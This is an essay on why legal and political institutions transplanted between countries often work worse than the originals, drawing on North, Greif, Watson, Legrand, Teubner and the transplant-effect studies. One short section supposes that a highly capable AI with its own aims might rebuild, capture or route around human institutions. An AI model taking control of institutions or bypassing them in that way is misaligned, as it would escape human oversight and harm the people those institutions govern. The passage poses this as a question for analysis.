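# The difficulty of transplanting legal and political institutions, and what it implies for advanced AI

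## What is an institution, and what would it mean to move one?

Legal and political institutions are the arrangements through which a society makes rules, settles disputes and gets its members to comply. Governments have adopted one another's institutions for about as long as law has existed, sometimes by choice and often under a conqueror. Lawyers use the term *legal transplant* for a rule or a whole system of law that moves from one country to another. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, trace most countries' present formal law to Europe, which exported it in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The copies have often worked worse than the originals, and scholars of law and economic development have argued for decades about why.

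People discussing advanced AI now face a version of the same problem when they ask whether a highly capable system could run on existing human institutions or would need different ones. In both settings, the answer depends on what an institution consists of.

### The rules of the game and the players

The economic historian Douglass North (1991) gave the most widely cited definition of institutions in *Institutions*: "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic, and social interaction". He also called them "the rules of the game". Some are *formal rules*, such as constitutions, statutes and property rights, which officials write down and enforce. Others are *informal norms*, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct, which people enforce on each other through reputation and social pressure.

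Most dealings involve both formal and informal enforcement. In their survey of the field, *Institutions* (2011), the economists Avner Greif and Christopher Kingston give the example of an ordinary job. A court will enforce the contract's promise of a wage for turning up, but it cannot measure how hard the employee works. The employer therefore secures effort informally, through the threat of not renewing the contract.

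Rules need enforcement. In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, North writes that it can come from a person's own conscience, retaliation by the injured party, or action by outsiders, whether neighbours or the state. An institution is therefore a set of rules together with the shared expectations and enforcement that make people follow them, and a statute book is only part of one.

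North also separates institutions, which are the rules, from organisations, which are the players. Organisations include firms, political parties, regulatory agencies and schools, and they invest in whatever skills the rules reward. Where piracy pays best, North remarks, organisations learn to be better pirates. The distinction matters because founding an organisation is easier than moving an institution. A foreign adviser can set up an anti-corruption agency in a few months, but North's reasoning suggests that its staff will become good at taking bribes if that remains the best-paid activity in the country.

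Informal norms also change much more slowly than formal rules. A new government can replace the formal rules overnight, but the norms persist. North argues that the resulting tension pushes both to adjust until society settles into something far less revolutionary than the revolutionaries promised. In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, he concluded that formerly communist economies of the early 1990s with no heritage of suitable norms would be slow to rebuild, with a very uncertain outcome.

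### Why anyone follows a rule

Treating institutions as rules does not explain why people follow some rules and ignore others. Greif and Kingston observe that drivers widely ignore the 65 mph speed limit on Massachusetts highways. Police sometimes stop a car doing 85 but never one doing 68. Saying that an informal rule sets the true limit at 75 would name this behaviour without explaining it.

Some economists, including Greif, Masahiko Aoki and Kaushik Basu, therefore describe institutions as *equilibria*. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their own behavior while everyone else's stays the same. Americans drive on the right because they expect others to do so and want to avoid a crash. Greif and Kingston use the example of a law requiring women to drive on the right and men on the left to show that enacting a rule is not enough, because drivers who expected others to obey this one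 would have no reason to obey it themselves.

Greif's best-known case involves no state. The Maghribi traders, a network of Jewish merchants in the medieval Mediterranean, reported cheats to one another by letter. A merchant whom the network had shut out had no reputation left to lose, so anyone who dealt with him could expect to be cheated. Each merchant therefore had a selfish reason to refuse to trade with him, and the network could punish cheats without a judge.

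The same analysis applies to courts and police, whose officials also make choices. In *Why some laws are obeyed, and some are almost ignored*, Kaushik Basu asks why putting some "ink on paper" should make drivers slow down, or make a traffic warden chase those who don't. Economists usually answer that a law changes the payoffs. Suppose a coal mine brings in revenue R at cost C, and a new law bans mining, with a probability p that the owner is caught and fined F. The owner now compares R − C − pF with zero, and may give up the mine. But p and F depend on officials catching and fining the owner, and the calculation assumes that they will.

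*The Republic of Beliefs* (Basu 2018), a lecture on Basu's book of the same name, treats the official as a player in the game. Two citizens can each cooperate or cheat. They get 7 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 8 and leaves the other with 1. Without a fine, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A fine of 2 for cheating reverses this, since a lone cheat then gets only 6. But an officer decides whether to impose the fine. Enforcing is always worth 1 to the officer, while looking away is worth 2 if anyone cheats (because of bribes, for example) and nothing if nobody does. The same statute therefore has two stable outcomes: either the citizens cooperate and the officer enforces, or the citizens cheat and the officer looks away.

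People can ignore a law that is in force, or keep following one that no longer is. *Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) gives an example of each. Connecticut banned the sale and use of contraceptives for many years, but shops sold them openly and no official intervened. In California, people went on applying Mexican law long after the United States took the territory and that law lost its force. The paper treats a law as "cheap talk", a statement that changes nothing physical and works only by coordinating what people, including judges and jailers, believe about each other.

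That is a strong claim, and it depends on an assumption Mailath and colleagues state openly, that people care only about physical outcomes. They accept that a law may also make people feel guilty, in which case the text itself would have some influence on behavior. How much is an empirical question. But according to Greif and Kingston, people learn guilt from parents, peers, schools and churches. Copying a country's legal code therefore does not reproduce the guilt its people feel about breaking it.

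The equilibrium approach also has problems. Its proponents have no agreed definition of an institution, and where several equilibria are possible, game theory often cannot predict which one a society will reach. Greif and Kingston regard the two approaches as complements. People learn from rules what to expect of each other, and those expectations motivate their behavior.

### A court and some elders

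For example, a court might open in a town where traders have always taken their disputes to the village elders. The court would settle disputes better because it can handle more complicated contracts, but a dispute gets settled only if both sides go to the same place.

| | Second trader uses the court | Second trader uses the elders |
|---|---|---|
| **First trader uses the court** | 3 each | 0 each |
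| **First trader uses the elders** | 0 each | 2 each |

If everyone uses the court, a trader who switches to the elders alone drops from 3 to 0. A trader who switches to the court alone while everyone else uses the elders drops from 2 to 0. Nobody gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are stable, although every trader would be better off if everyone used the court.

What would make a trader switch? Let q be the share of other traders whom the trader expects to use the court, and suppose that disputes arise with all of them equally often. Going to court is then worth 3q on average, and going to the elders is worth 2(1 − q). The court is the better choice when

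3q > 2(1 − q), that is, when q > 0.4.

So a trader switches to the court only when expecting more than 40% of the others to use it. At 30%, the court is worth 0.9 and the elders 1.4, so a sensible trader stays with the elders. At 50%, the court is worth 1.5 and the elders 1, so the trader switches. Once expectations pass the threshold, each trader who switches gives the rest more reason to follow. Below it, early movers find too few others using the court and go back to the elders.

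Suppose the government publishes a statute opening the court to all traders and does nothing else. The payoffs in the table stay the same. A trader who expects the others to keep going to the elders still gets 2 by joining them and 0 by going to court, so he has no reason to switch.

A statute can still matter if it shifts expectations. Greif and Kingston interpret formal rule-making as an attempt to change many people's expectations at once, and to convince each person that the others' expectations have changed too. They cite the political scientist Barry Weingast's account of seventeenth-century England, in which a new constitution specified which acts by the king would lead the rival Whig and Tory parties to resist together. The constitution worked because both parties had reason to act on it. They had just joined forces to overthrow one king, and each knew that a breach could later lead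 to the loss of its own rights.

The example favors the court by assuming that someone will enforce its judgment. If traders think this happens only half the time, a visit by both parties is worth 1.5 on average instead of 3, and the threshold rises to 2/(1.5 + 2), or about 57%. At that level of enforcement, the town would also be worse off if everyone used the court than if everyone went to the elders. Traders may therefore have good reason to refuse to use a new court.

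In real towns, a working court can also influence disputes that never reach it, because a party who could credibly leave and sue will get a better ruling from the elders. Greif and Kingston describe research on this effect. They also describe a model by the economist Rachel Kranton that has the same structure as the court and the elders. In her model, people trade either with acquaintances or in an open market. When few people use the market, finding a partner there takes too long, so everyone keeps trading with acquaintances and the market stays small. A society can remain in the worse of two such arrangements indefinitely, unless a shock or coordinated effort moves enough people at once.

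### What fits on paper

A government that admires another country's courts can copy much of them. Statutes, procedural manuals, collected precedents and organisation charts are texts that translators can finish in months.

No one can copy the traders' expectations of each other, or the clerks and judges who know how to run a trial and count on their colleagues to do the same. Nor can anyone copy legitimacy, the public's belief that the court has a right to decide. The threat of force behind a judgment must also be credible. Greif and Kingston set out what a working punishment requires: the punishers must know whom to punish and when, they must want to do it, they must have the physical means, and the offender must be unable to escape. Describing these conditions in a manual does not bring them about.

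In *The Missing Dimension of Stateness*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) divides the capacity of a state's institutions into four parts: organisational design and management, the design of the political system, the basis of its legitimacy, and social and cultural factors. He argues that most of the knowledge outsiders can transfer concerns the first. Even written law depends on unwritten knowledge. Berkowitz and colleagues argue that a legal code works only where people understand its rules and the values beneath them.

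*What Makes an Economy Productive and Progressive?*, by the economist Richard Nelson, distinguishes physical from social technologies, an idea he developed with Bhaven Sampat. A cake recipe, with its ingredients, steps and oven, is a *physical technology*. When several people bake the cake together, somebody must also divide up and coordinate the work, which the recipe doesn't cover. A way of organising people to get something done is a *social technology*. On Nelson's account, institutions are largely what supports social technologies and holds them in place.

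Nelson gives several reasons why social technologies are harder to copy than physical ones. Equipment and materials tightly constrain what a physical process can do, whereas an organisation's results depend on what its members want and how they understand their jobs. Engineers can test a prototype in a laboratory, but a court or ministry has to learn while operating, when so many other things change at once that nobody can be sure what caused an improvement. One of his examples is the multidivisional company, which splits a large business into divisions under a central office. Its form varied considerably from firm to firm, and even the people nominally in charge seem not to have known in detail how their own system worked, so they could hardly have given full instructions to anyone trying to copy it.

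The economist Vernon Ruttan is more hopeful. He has argued that societies can direct institutional reform quite well, citing agricultural research stations, which have succeeded in the United States, Japan and a number of developing countries. Nelson accepts that they succeeded but sees in their history the same uncertain search for structures that work. The multidivisional company also spread fairly quickly among American firms that made many products, so social technologies can be copied, though they usually need a good deal of local adjustment.

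### Why the question arises for AI

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, acquires most of its knowledge from text. It learns from many statutes, manuals, precedents and descriptions of custom, so some people argue that it has the written part of human institutions but lacks the rest. An AI much more capable than present systems, with aims that required the cooperation or control of many people or machines, would have three broad options. It could *rebuild*, creating its own institutions. It could *capture*, taking control of existing ones. Or it could *route around* institutions, achieving its aims without them, as a trader who demands payment in advance needs neither the court nor the elders.

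## Does borrowed law work as it did in its home country?

Comparative lawyers, who study how legal systems differ and influence one another, have argued about this question since the 1970s. Some think rules move between countries easily and always have. Others think a rule depends so heavily on the society around it that it becomes a different rule when another country adopts it. In the late 1990s, economists began to contribute evidence from ratings of courts and officials in dozens of countries. Their data suggest that borrowed law often works worse than home-grown law, but that countries which adapted it or were already familiar with it mostly avoided this problem.

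### The case that most law is borrowed

The legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants*, first published in 1974, that laws move easily from one society to another. The examples in the second edition (Watson 1993) run from ancient Near Eastern laws about goring oxen to English law in New Zealand. In a later passage, quoted by the intellectual-property lawyer Alexander Peukert, Watson called borrowing "the principal way in which the law has developed" at most times and in most places. He was arguing against the old idea that law expresses the spirit of a people. Governments constantly copy each other's laws, which should be of little use to them if that idea were right.

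*Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* (Graziadei 2006) dates the revival of Roman law to about 1070, when scholars in Bologna began to study the texts compiled under the emperor Justinian five centuries earlier. No ruler enforced those texts at the time, but universities trained generations of judges, advocates and administrators in them, and these men carried Roman ideas into the courts of most of continental Europe and Scotland. England borrowed less, partly because it already had central courts whose lawyers learned on the job rather than at a university. Colonists later took the Roman tradition to Latin America and South Africa.

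Watson argues that lawyers prefer Roman law to new rules of their own because their profession argues from authority. A judge who can cite a respected text, even a foreign one, is on safer ground than one who invents a solution. Chance and mistakes about the foreign law also play a part. On this account, law can develop with little regard to the society it governs.

The history of land registration fits Watson's account well. In nineteenth-century South Australia, Robert Torrens campaigned for a public register of land titles that still bears his name. Graziadei credits the scheme to Ulrich Hübbe, a German immigrant who modelled it on the practice of the Hanseatic trading cities. French colonial officials then introduced versions of it in Tunisia, Madagascar and Morocco, although France itself registered land quite differently. Few of the people using it knew of its north German origin.

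Watson thought borrowing was so easy that a single basic code of private law for the whole Western world would be fairly simple to draft. He did not think it was indispensable, since Roman law made some of its greatest advances in the late Republic, when Greek culture was transforming Rome but, by his account, not its law. His evidence shows that lawmakers copy rules and that the copies last. It shows much less about whether the copies do the same job as the originals, and Watson thought comparative lawyers should study the existence of similar rules rather than how they operate in society.

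### Legrand's objection

The comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand replied that no legal transplant has ever taken place. In *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, the Portuguese translation of a 1997 article, he starts from the claim that a rule consists of both words and meaning, and would not be a rule without the meaning. The words supply some of that meaning, but much of it comes from the people who interpret them, who draw on their schooling, their language and their country's history. When a legislature copies a foreign statute, it gets only the words. Its own judges and lawyers then read them in the light of their own assumptions, and the result is a different rule.

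Legrand (1996), in *European Legal Systems Are Not Converging*, finds traces of these assumptions even in how lawyers cite cases. English lawyers use the names of the parties, which he connects with an old view of the courts as arbitrators between two real litigants. French lawyers give the court and the date instead, because they see the decision as coming from an organ of the state. Legrand was arguing against scholars who thought that Europe's legal systems were merging because their statutes looked increasingly alike.

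Watson and Legrand's disagreement shows in their dispute over English and Scottish contract law. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission had reported that English and Scottish teams working on a shared contract law kept running into opposed habits of thought, even where both had assumed they agreed. Watson found this too academic. He wrote that practising lawyers and business people in the two countries notice only the differences in the rules, often with irritation. Legrand quotes the passage at length as proof that Watson had reduced law to empty sentences.

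Some of the evidence supports Legrand. The French civil code of 1804 has an article on damage done by things in a person's custody. French judges built a system of strict liability on it, under which the custodian pays even when not at fault. Italy and the Netherlands had codes largely translated from the French one, but Graziadei notes that neither country's law developed this way. Courts outside France often kept closer to the letter of the code than French courts did.

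But the same example is a problem for Legrand. The French moved furthest from the text, and nobody could have predicted this from its wording. If a change of meaning makes a new rule, then the rule of 1804 did not survive in France either, and keeping a rule over time is as impossible as moving it across borders. Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, also objects that Legrand offers no clear way to trace how a whole culture shows up in a particular rule, and that he does not explain the many quick, smooth transfers between Western countries. Mousourakis (2013), in *Legal Transplants and Legal Development*, likewise thinks that Legrand's side exaggerates cultural differences and contradicts the historical record.

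### The tomato plant

Watson, who grew tomatoes, answered Legrand with an analogy. He raised seedlings and sold them to buyers, who planted them in gardens with different soil, fertiliser and sunlight, where they might flourish or wither. If Watson understood Legrand correctly, Legrand would have to say that a seedling moved this way was no longer the same plant, and conclude that nobody had transplanted anything.

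Watson added that he had never believed a rule stays the same when another country adopts it. He also thought that Legrand's argument proved too much, because if differences in meaning were enough to make different rules, no country would have a single law of its own. A ban on cocaine, for example, means one thing to a petty dealer who sees no other way out of the ghetto, and another to an occasional user, to the neighbours and to the police, even though they all live in one town under the same statute.

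Watson and Legrand disagreed about what law is, and they used "transplant" in different senses. Watson counts it as a transplant when one society copies another's rules, concepts or legal structures, because the copying shapes the borrower's later law. Legrand thinks a transplant would require the meaning to arrive with the words, which he believes never happens. Foljanty (2015), in *Legal Transfers as Processes of Cultural Translation*, calls both positions quite extreme and points out that Legrand never doubted that legislators use foreign models.

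A government considering a foreign bankruptcy code wants to know whether it will work as well as it did in its home country, a practical question that neither definition addresses. If people obey laws because they expect others to, as the equilibrium view holds, then countries can copy laws often and still be disappointed by the results. Watson would then be right about how often copying happens, and Legrand would be right that something important does not transfer.

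### Kidneys and carburettors

Otto Kahn-Freund, a German-born labour lawyer who taught in Britain, had already tried to say which laws can be transplanted successfully. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (Kahn-Freund, 1974), a lecture he gave in June 1973, he placed legal rules on a scale between moving a carburettor from one car to another, which only requires fitting it properly, and transplanting a kidney, which the body may reject.

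Rules on a shipowner's liability for cargo are among the easiest to transfer, and countries have harmonized them by treaty. Borrowing is also fairly safe when it helps the law catch up with a change that both societies have already been through, as when Britain drew on Australian and New Zealand law to reform divorce. The risk of rejection is greatest when a government imports a law to *produce* a social change at home. Kahn-Freund's examples included restrictions on strikes and bans on racial discrimination.

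Even technical law can be hard to transplant. Britain accepted international rules on bills of lading, the documents that cover goods carried by sea, but refused to join the Geneva conventions of 1930 and 1931 on bills of exchange and cheques. Both subjects are far removed from religion and family life, and Kahn-Freund attributes the different outcomes to the legal profession. British lawyers had codified the law on bills of exchange in 1882 and were proud of the result. The conventions also protected an innocent buyer of a forged bill, which conflicted with their settled belief that nothing can make a forgery valid.

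This helps to explain why Kahn-Freund thought that constitutional and procedural rules are harder to transplant than most. They allocate power, and whoever holds power under the old rules has a reason to resist the new ones. A change in the law of sale may have little effect on a merchant, but a change in trial procedure alters the daily work of judges, prosecutors and advocates, and the reformers depend on those same people to carry it out. Graziadei observes that when Italy reformed its criminal justice system along American lines in the 1980s, it left out several crucial parts of the model.

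Procedure can be transplanted when a ruling power brings it. South Africa, Quebec, Louisiana and the Philippines all have "mixed" legal systems, in which private law comes mainly from continental Europe, while constitutional law, court structure and procedure come largely from Britain or the United States. The existing private law stayed in place when new rulers brought in their own public law. This still fits Kahn-Freund's point about power, because the new rulers controlled the courts and could decide how to run them. But it means that the difficulty of transplanting a rule depends on who is doing it as well as on the type of rule.

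### Good faith in British law

Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist then at the London School of Economics, thought it misleading to compare borrowed law to a transplanted organ. The body either accepts an organ or rejects it, and an accepted organ goes on doing its old job. Teubner proposed the term *legal irritant* instead, because an imported rule unsettles the law around it. Lawyers then have to rework both that law and the imported rule, with results that nobody planned.

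Teubner's example is a European directive of 1993 on unfair terms in consumer contracts, which Britain put into effect the following year. Under the directive, a term is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Good faith was a familiar principle on the Continent, but British judges had rejected it, most bluntly in *Walford v Miles* (1992), where they called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". The directive now required them to apply the phrase. Teubner expected them to turn it into something new, partly because of their legal tradition and partly because British firms do business differently from continental ones. He therefore expected a measure meant to make European contract law more uniform to create new differences.

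English law went on to treat good faith in its own way. In *Yam Seng v International Trade Corporation* (2013), a High Court judge found an implied duty of good faith in a commercial distribution agreement, a kind of contract that the directive did not cover. English courts have still not accepted a general duty. This is broadly what Teubner predicted, but his prediction would have been hard to refute, because he ruled out a clean rejection and a perfect copy, and almost any real history will fall between the two.

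Turkey shows how long the reworking can take. In 1926 Kemal Atatürk's new republic replaced Islamic family and property law with codes taken from Switzerland. Most of the population resisted the secular order, and Graziadei describes official and unofficial law as still coexisting eighty years later. Ernst Hirsch, a Jewish commercial lawyer who left Germany after 1933, taught in Turkey for almost two decades and drafted its commercial code of 1956. Foljanty quotes his description of a "slow amalgamation procedure" through which foreign law loses its foreign character. By that standard, ten years would have been much too soon to judge the Swiss codes.

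### Does the family of law matter?

Examples like these can show that borrowed law sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. To learn how often it works, and why, researchers need to compare many countries, using some measure of how well the law operates in each.

In *Law and Finance* (1998), the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio López-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny scored 49 non-socialist countries on their written protections for shareholders and creditors. They sorted the countries into four legal families: English common law, in which judges' past decisions are a main source of law, and the French, German and Scandinavian branches of civil law, which relies mainly on codes and statutes. The common-law countries scored highest. Because most countries had received their legal family from a conqueror or coloniser, the family looked like a cause of good or bad investor protection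 rather than a result of it. Some readers concluded that a poor country should import the common law.

Berkowitz and colleagues grouped the same 49 countries by how they acquired their law. *Origins* developed their legal order mainly at home. *Receptive transplants* imported it but either adapted it or were already familiar with its principles. *Unreceptive transplants* imported it without adapting it or being familiar with its principles. The table gives the average scores for written law under both groupings. Higher scores mean better protection.

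| Group | Countries | Shareholder rights | Creditor rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English family | 18 | 4.00 | 3.11 |
| French family | 21 | 2.33 | 1.58 |
| German family | 6 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Scandinavian family | 4 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Origins | 10 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Receptive transplants | 11 | 3.27 | 1.91 |
| Unreceptive transplants | 28 | 2.89 | 2.58 |

Investor-protection statutes differ clearly between legal families but hardly at all between the three transplant groups, and the small gaps between those groups could easily be chance. The unreceptive countries have slightly better creditor rights on paper. If their courts work worse, weaker statutes are unlikely to be the reason.

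Later studies have also challenged the legal-origins work. In *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), the legal scholar Holger Spamann went back to the statutes and corrected the shareholder-rights scores of 33 out of 46 countries. With the corrected scores, the common-law advantage in shareholder protection disappeared. Daniel Klerman and colleagues, in *Legal Origin or Colonial History?* (2011), found that differences in economic growth were more closely related to which empire had ruled a country than to its legal family. British rule brought schools, railways and trade as well as the common law, and in most of the data these appear together.

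### How the transplant study worked

The ten origins are Britain, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the United States, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The other 39 countries in the sample are transplants. Berkowitz and colleagues classed a transplant as receptive if it adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or at least made an informed choice between alternatives. They also classed it as receptive if its people already knew the basic principles of that law when it arrived.

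Eleven countries counted as receptive. Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan qualified because they adapted the law they borrowed. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Belgium qualified because they were familiar with it, and Italy and the Netherlands met both conditions. The other 28 countries include Nigeria, Peru, Spain and Singapore. Whether a country chose its law or had it imposed did not determine whether it was receptive. Belgium counts as receptive even though Napoleon's armies brought French law there, while Colombia does not, even though it freely chose a Spanish code after independence.

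To measure *legality*, meaning how well legal institutions work in practice, the study combined five ratings from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale of 0 to 10. The ratings cover the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, the safety of property from government seizure, and the safety of contracts from government repudiation. Because they tend to rise and fall together, a standard statistical technique (principal components analysis) can merge them into one index that captures about 85% of their variation. A country rated 10 on all five would score 21.9. The average score was 16.05, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread around the average, was 4.32.

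The researchers then looked for the formula that best predicts a country's legality. After they dropped the factors that made no clear difference, this remained:

legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if an unreceptive transplant) − 2.1 (if in the French family) + 4.3 (if an OECD member)

The formula uses membership at the start of 1994 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich market democracies. It predicts a score of 21.0 for a country like Australia, a receptive OECD member with English law, and 11.7 for Colombia, an unreceptive non-member with French-style law.

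The −3.0 in the formula is the *transplant effect* (−3.017 before rounding). It equals 70% of a standard deviation, or a loss of about 1.4 points on each of the five ten-point scales. Belonging to the French family lowers the score by 2.060, or 48% of a standard deviation. The formula omits receptive transplants because their scores were statistically indistinguishable from the origins' scores. On these figures, importing law does no lasting harm if the importing country adapts it or already understands it.

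Berkowitz and colleagues found that an unreceptive transplant lowers legality by 3.017 points, and that countries with lower legality are poorer. They found no sign that such a transplant also lowers income directly. Each point of legality goes with a rise of 0.329 in the natural logarithm of income per head, so the indirect effect is 0.329 × −3.017, or about −1.0. That corresponds to multiplying income by e^−1.0, or about 0.37, so an unreceptive transplant goes with an income roughly 63% lower than that of an otherwise similar country. They calculated that Colombia, where income per head was $1,400 in 1994, would have had about $3,785 with a receptive transplant.

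That is a huge effect to attribute to how a legislature handled a code in the 1850s, and the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a plausible range from about 32% to about 80%. It also assumes that good courts make countries rich. But rich countries can also afford better courts, and the people who compile such ratings may rate a country more highly because it is rich. The legality index and income per head have a correlation of 0.91, so the data cannot easily separate these explanations.

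### How far to trust it

The result survived several checks. Reclassifying the United States, Finland and Norway as receptive transplants made no substantive difference, and treating Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive slightly increased the transplant effect. With a different set of ratings, from 1997 and 1998, the transplant effect rose to 87% of a standard deviation, the French effect fell to 35%, and the implied loss of income was about 59%.

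None of these checks addresses hindsight bias. Scholars who decide whether Chile "adapted" its law in the 1850s know how Chile turned out, and that knowledge could have influenced some of the coding. The study classes Uruguay as unreceptive, although it modelled its codes largely on those of Argentina, a neighbour with a similar legal past. Venezuela, which copied Chile, is also classed as unreceptive. The study requires a shared history to still be visible in legal practice when the law arrives, but deciding whether it is visible enough takes judgment. A fairer test would use coders who saw only the legislative record, with the country's name removed.

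Countries that were familiar with the law they borrowed also differed from other countries in other ways. Australia, Canada and New Zealand knew English law because English-speaking settlers took it with them, often while violently dispossessing the people already there. The settlers also brought literacy, capital, commercial contacts and habits of local government, any of which might explain why these countries have good courts today. The comparison therefore cannot show that Kenya would have had courts as good as Australia's if more Kenyans had understood English law in 1900.

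OECD membership is a more technical problem, and possibly a worse one. The formula holds membership constant, so it compares members with members and non-members with non-members. But only four of the 28 unreceptive countries were members (Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey), and only three of the other 21 were non-members (Argentina, Chile and Israel). The −3.0 figure therefore depends heavily on these seven countries. Reclassifying Spain's or Argentina's legal history would change it much more than reclassifying Nigeria's.

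Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that bad transplants kept countries poor and badly governed, and so kept them out of the OECD. If so, holding membership constant leaves out some of the damage. They put the full gap between a typical unreceptive outsider and a receptive or original member at 7.3 points, but that figure also includes the effects of everything else that separates rich democracies from other countries. They deny that OECD membership is just a stand-in for wealth, because it does not predict income once legality is taken into account. That holds for the earlier ratings, but with the ratings from 1997 and 1998, membership does predict income directly.

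The evidence that the manner of transplanting matters is stronger than the evidence that it matters *more* than the legal family. The two effects, 3.0 and 2.1, differ by about one point, and each has a standard error of between 0.7 and 1, so the difference could well be due to chance. The finding that receptive transplants match the origin countries is also uncertain, because with eleven countries in the group, a real but modest shortfall could go undetected.

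Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan are exceptions. All four count as unreceptive, yet they became rich, and international investors have long regarded the courts of Singapore and Hong Kong as among the most reliable in Asia. If a colony with no prior knowledge of English law could develop such courts within a century or so, countries can overcome a bad start. The study's figure of 63% is much less secure than its narrower conclusion that countries with similar statutes have very different courts, and that part of the difference correlates with whether anyone adapted the law to local conditions.

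### Japan, Colombia and Russia

The statistics don't show what "fitting the law to the place" involves. Japan, which had already adapted Chinese codes in the eighth century, adapted Western law after the Meiji restoration of 1868 brought a modernising government to power. Western states were pressing the country to adopt law they recognised, and doing so took about thirty years. The government reorganised the courts in the 1870s, and judges introduced Western ideas piecemeal through their decisions before any comprehensive code existed. Early drafts of the civil and commercial codes followed French law, but the civil code of 1898 relied mainly on German law and left room for local custom. John Henry Wigmore, an American jurist who watched the process, concluded that the codes were "not in conflict with existing custom".

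By the time the codes came into force, Japan had courts, judges with some experience of Western concepts, and drafters who had compared two foreign systems and rejected one. Japan later imposed its codes on Taiwan and Korea, whose inhabitants had no such chance to choose or amend them. Berkowitz and colleagues classify Japan as receptive and the two colonies as unreceptive, although the texts were largely the same.

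Colombia copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 nearly word for word, and the few changes it made suggest that the legislators did not know what the provisions were for. The Spanish code required state approval to form a corporation, as was still common in Europe, but Colombia dropped the requirement. Near the end of the century it revised its code following Chilean law and made approval compulsory, by which time most other countries had relaxed their rules. The legislative record gives no reason for either decision. Colombia had few trained lawyers at the time, and Berkowitz and colleagues infer that the legislature adopted these laws without really considering their contents.

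They cautiously recommend that a country borrow from a system with a similar heritage or else spend heavily on legal information and training before it adopts anything. They also warn against expecting quick economic results. Japan's experience fits this advice, but Japan in 1868 also had a literate population and a government able to enforce its decisions. Its careful drafting may have been a sign of that strength as much as a cause of what followed.

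Russia in the 1990s is a harder case for the theory, because the drafters of its company law did try to adapt it to local conditions. Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman, two American law professors, helped draft the 1995 law and explained their approach in *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law* (1996). American company law relies on experienced judges to apply broad standards such as a director's duty of loyalty. Russia had few such judges, so the drafters relied on the courts as little as possible. Shareholders would vote on major transactions, and any deal in which an insider had an interest would need approval from the shareholders or from directors with no personal stake. Where they could, the drafters replaced standards with simple rules whose breach anyone could see.

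Cumulative voting shows how the design was meant to work. Under ordinary voting, a shareholder with 51% of the shares can fill every seat on the board. Under cumulative voting, each share carries as many votes as there are seats, and its owner can give them all to one candidate. A group with more than 1/(n + 1) of the shares can then be sure of one seat on a board of n. On a nine-member board, just over 10% is enough. The minority gets a director who can see the accounts and object to a crooked deal, without having to persuade a judge.

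Russia's company law did not work as its drafters had hoped. Berkowitz and colleagues describe it as the most sophisticated in the region, but they also describe the violation of shareholders' rights there as systematic. Looking back in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), Black, Kraakman and their Russian colleague Anna Tarassova wrote that the government had sold or given away thousands of state companies before it could stop insiders from looting them. It had let some of the largest go cheaply to men already known for dishonest dealing. Managers stripped assets and ignored the votes and approvals that the law required. Shareholders still had to go to court, and the courts were as weak as the drafters had assumed. The new owners also used their money to corrupt officials further and to block reforms that might have restrained them.

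## Why do copied institutions often keep the form and lose the function?

Russia's company law threatened people who had the power to defeat it, but countries also get very different results from rules that hardly anyone opposes. Nearly every government has signed a postal convention that requires wrongly addressed foreign letters to be returned to the sending country within 30 days. The economist Alberto Chong and three colleagues tested compliance by mailing ten misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries. *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016) reports that Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten letters within 90 days, while 25 countries, including Egypt, Ghana and Honduras, returned none in that time.

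The written rule was the same everywhere, but governments differed in *state capability*, their ability to carry out their own policies. Researchers have several explanations for why copying a capable state's laws and agencies so often fails to reproduce its capability.

### Rewards for looking reformed

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) uses the term *isomorphic mimicry* for when a government agency copies the outward form of a working organisation without its function. Similarly, the scarlet kingsnake has no venom, but predators avoid it because it has the red, yellow and black bands of the deadly coral snake.

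One explanation is how these institutions are funded. A restaurant that serves bad food loses its customers, but a police force or land registry has no competitor, and its budget comes from a ministry or a foreign donor. The donor has to justify its spending within a few years. Results such as less corruption take longer and are hard to measure, so the donor checks whether parliament has passed a law and whether officials have attended the training. An agency that does these things gets its next grant, and it has little to gain from the riskier work of enforcing the law. Its managers also lack an agreed measure of results, so they judge their staff on whether they follow procedure.

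Uganda once scored 99 out of 100 for its anti-corruption laws in an international rating, but it also had the widest gap between law and practice of any country rated. In the Solomon Islands, donors responded to a civil conflict by helping to pay for a modern courthouse. Local workers built it with few setbacks, but the courts seldom use it. A police station two blocks away has a backlog of hundreds of cases, most of which could be settled without a courthouse.

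Donors explain only part of this, since professional bodies and international rankings create similar pressure in countries that receive little aid. Institutions that only copy the form are also hard to identify early on. Japan's new courts of the 1870s must have looked like imitations too, and an agency that will eventually work well may start with little more than a building and a rulebook. A better test is whether the form survives once the rewards for it stop, and whether it produces anything useful.

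### The arithmetic of catching up

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also measured how far weak states are from strong ones. They averaged three sets of ratings of state capability and rescaled them from 0, the lowest score on record (typically Somalia's), to 10, the highest (typically Singapore's). They counted states above 6.5, roughly Uruguay's level, as strong. A typical rich country scores 8. In 2012, only eight of 102 developing countries scored above 6.5, while 49 scored below 4. In 36 of those, capability had been falling since 1996.

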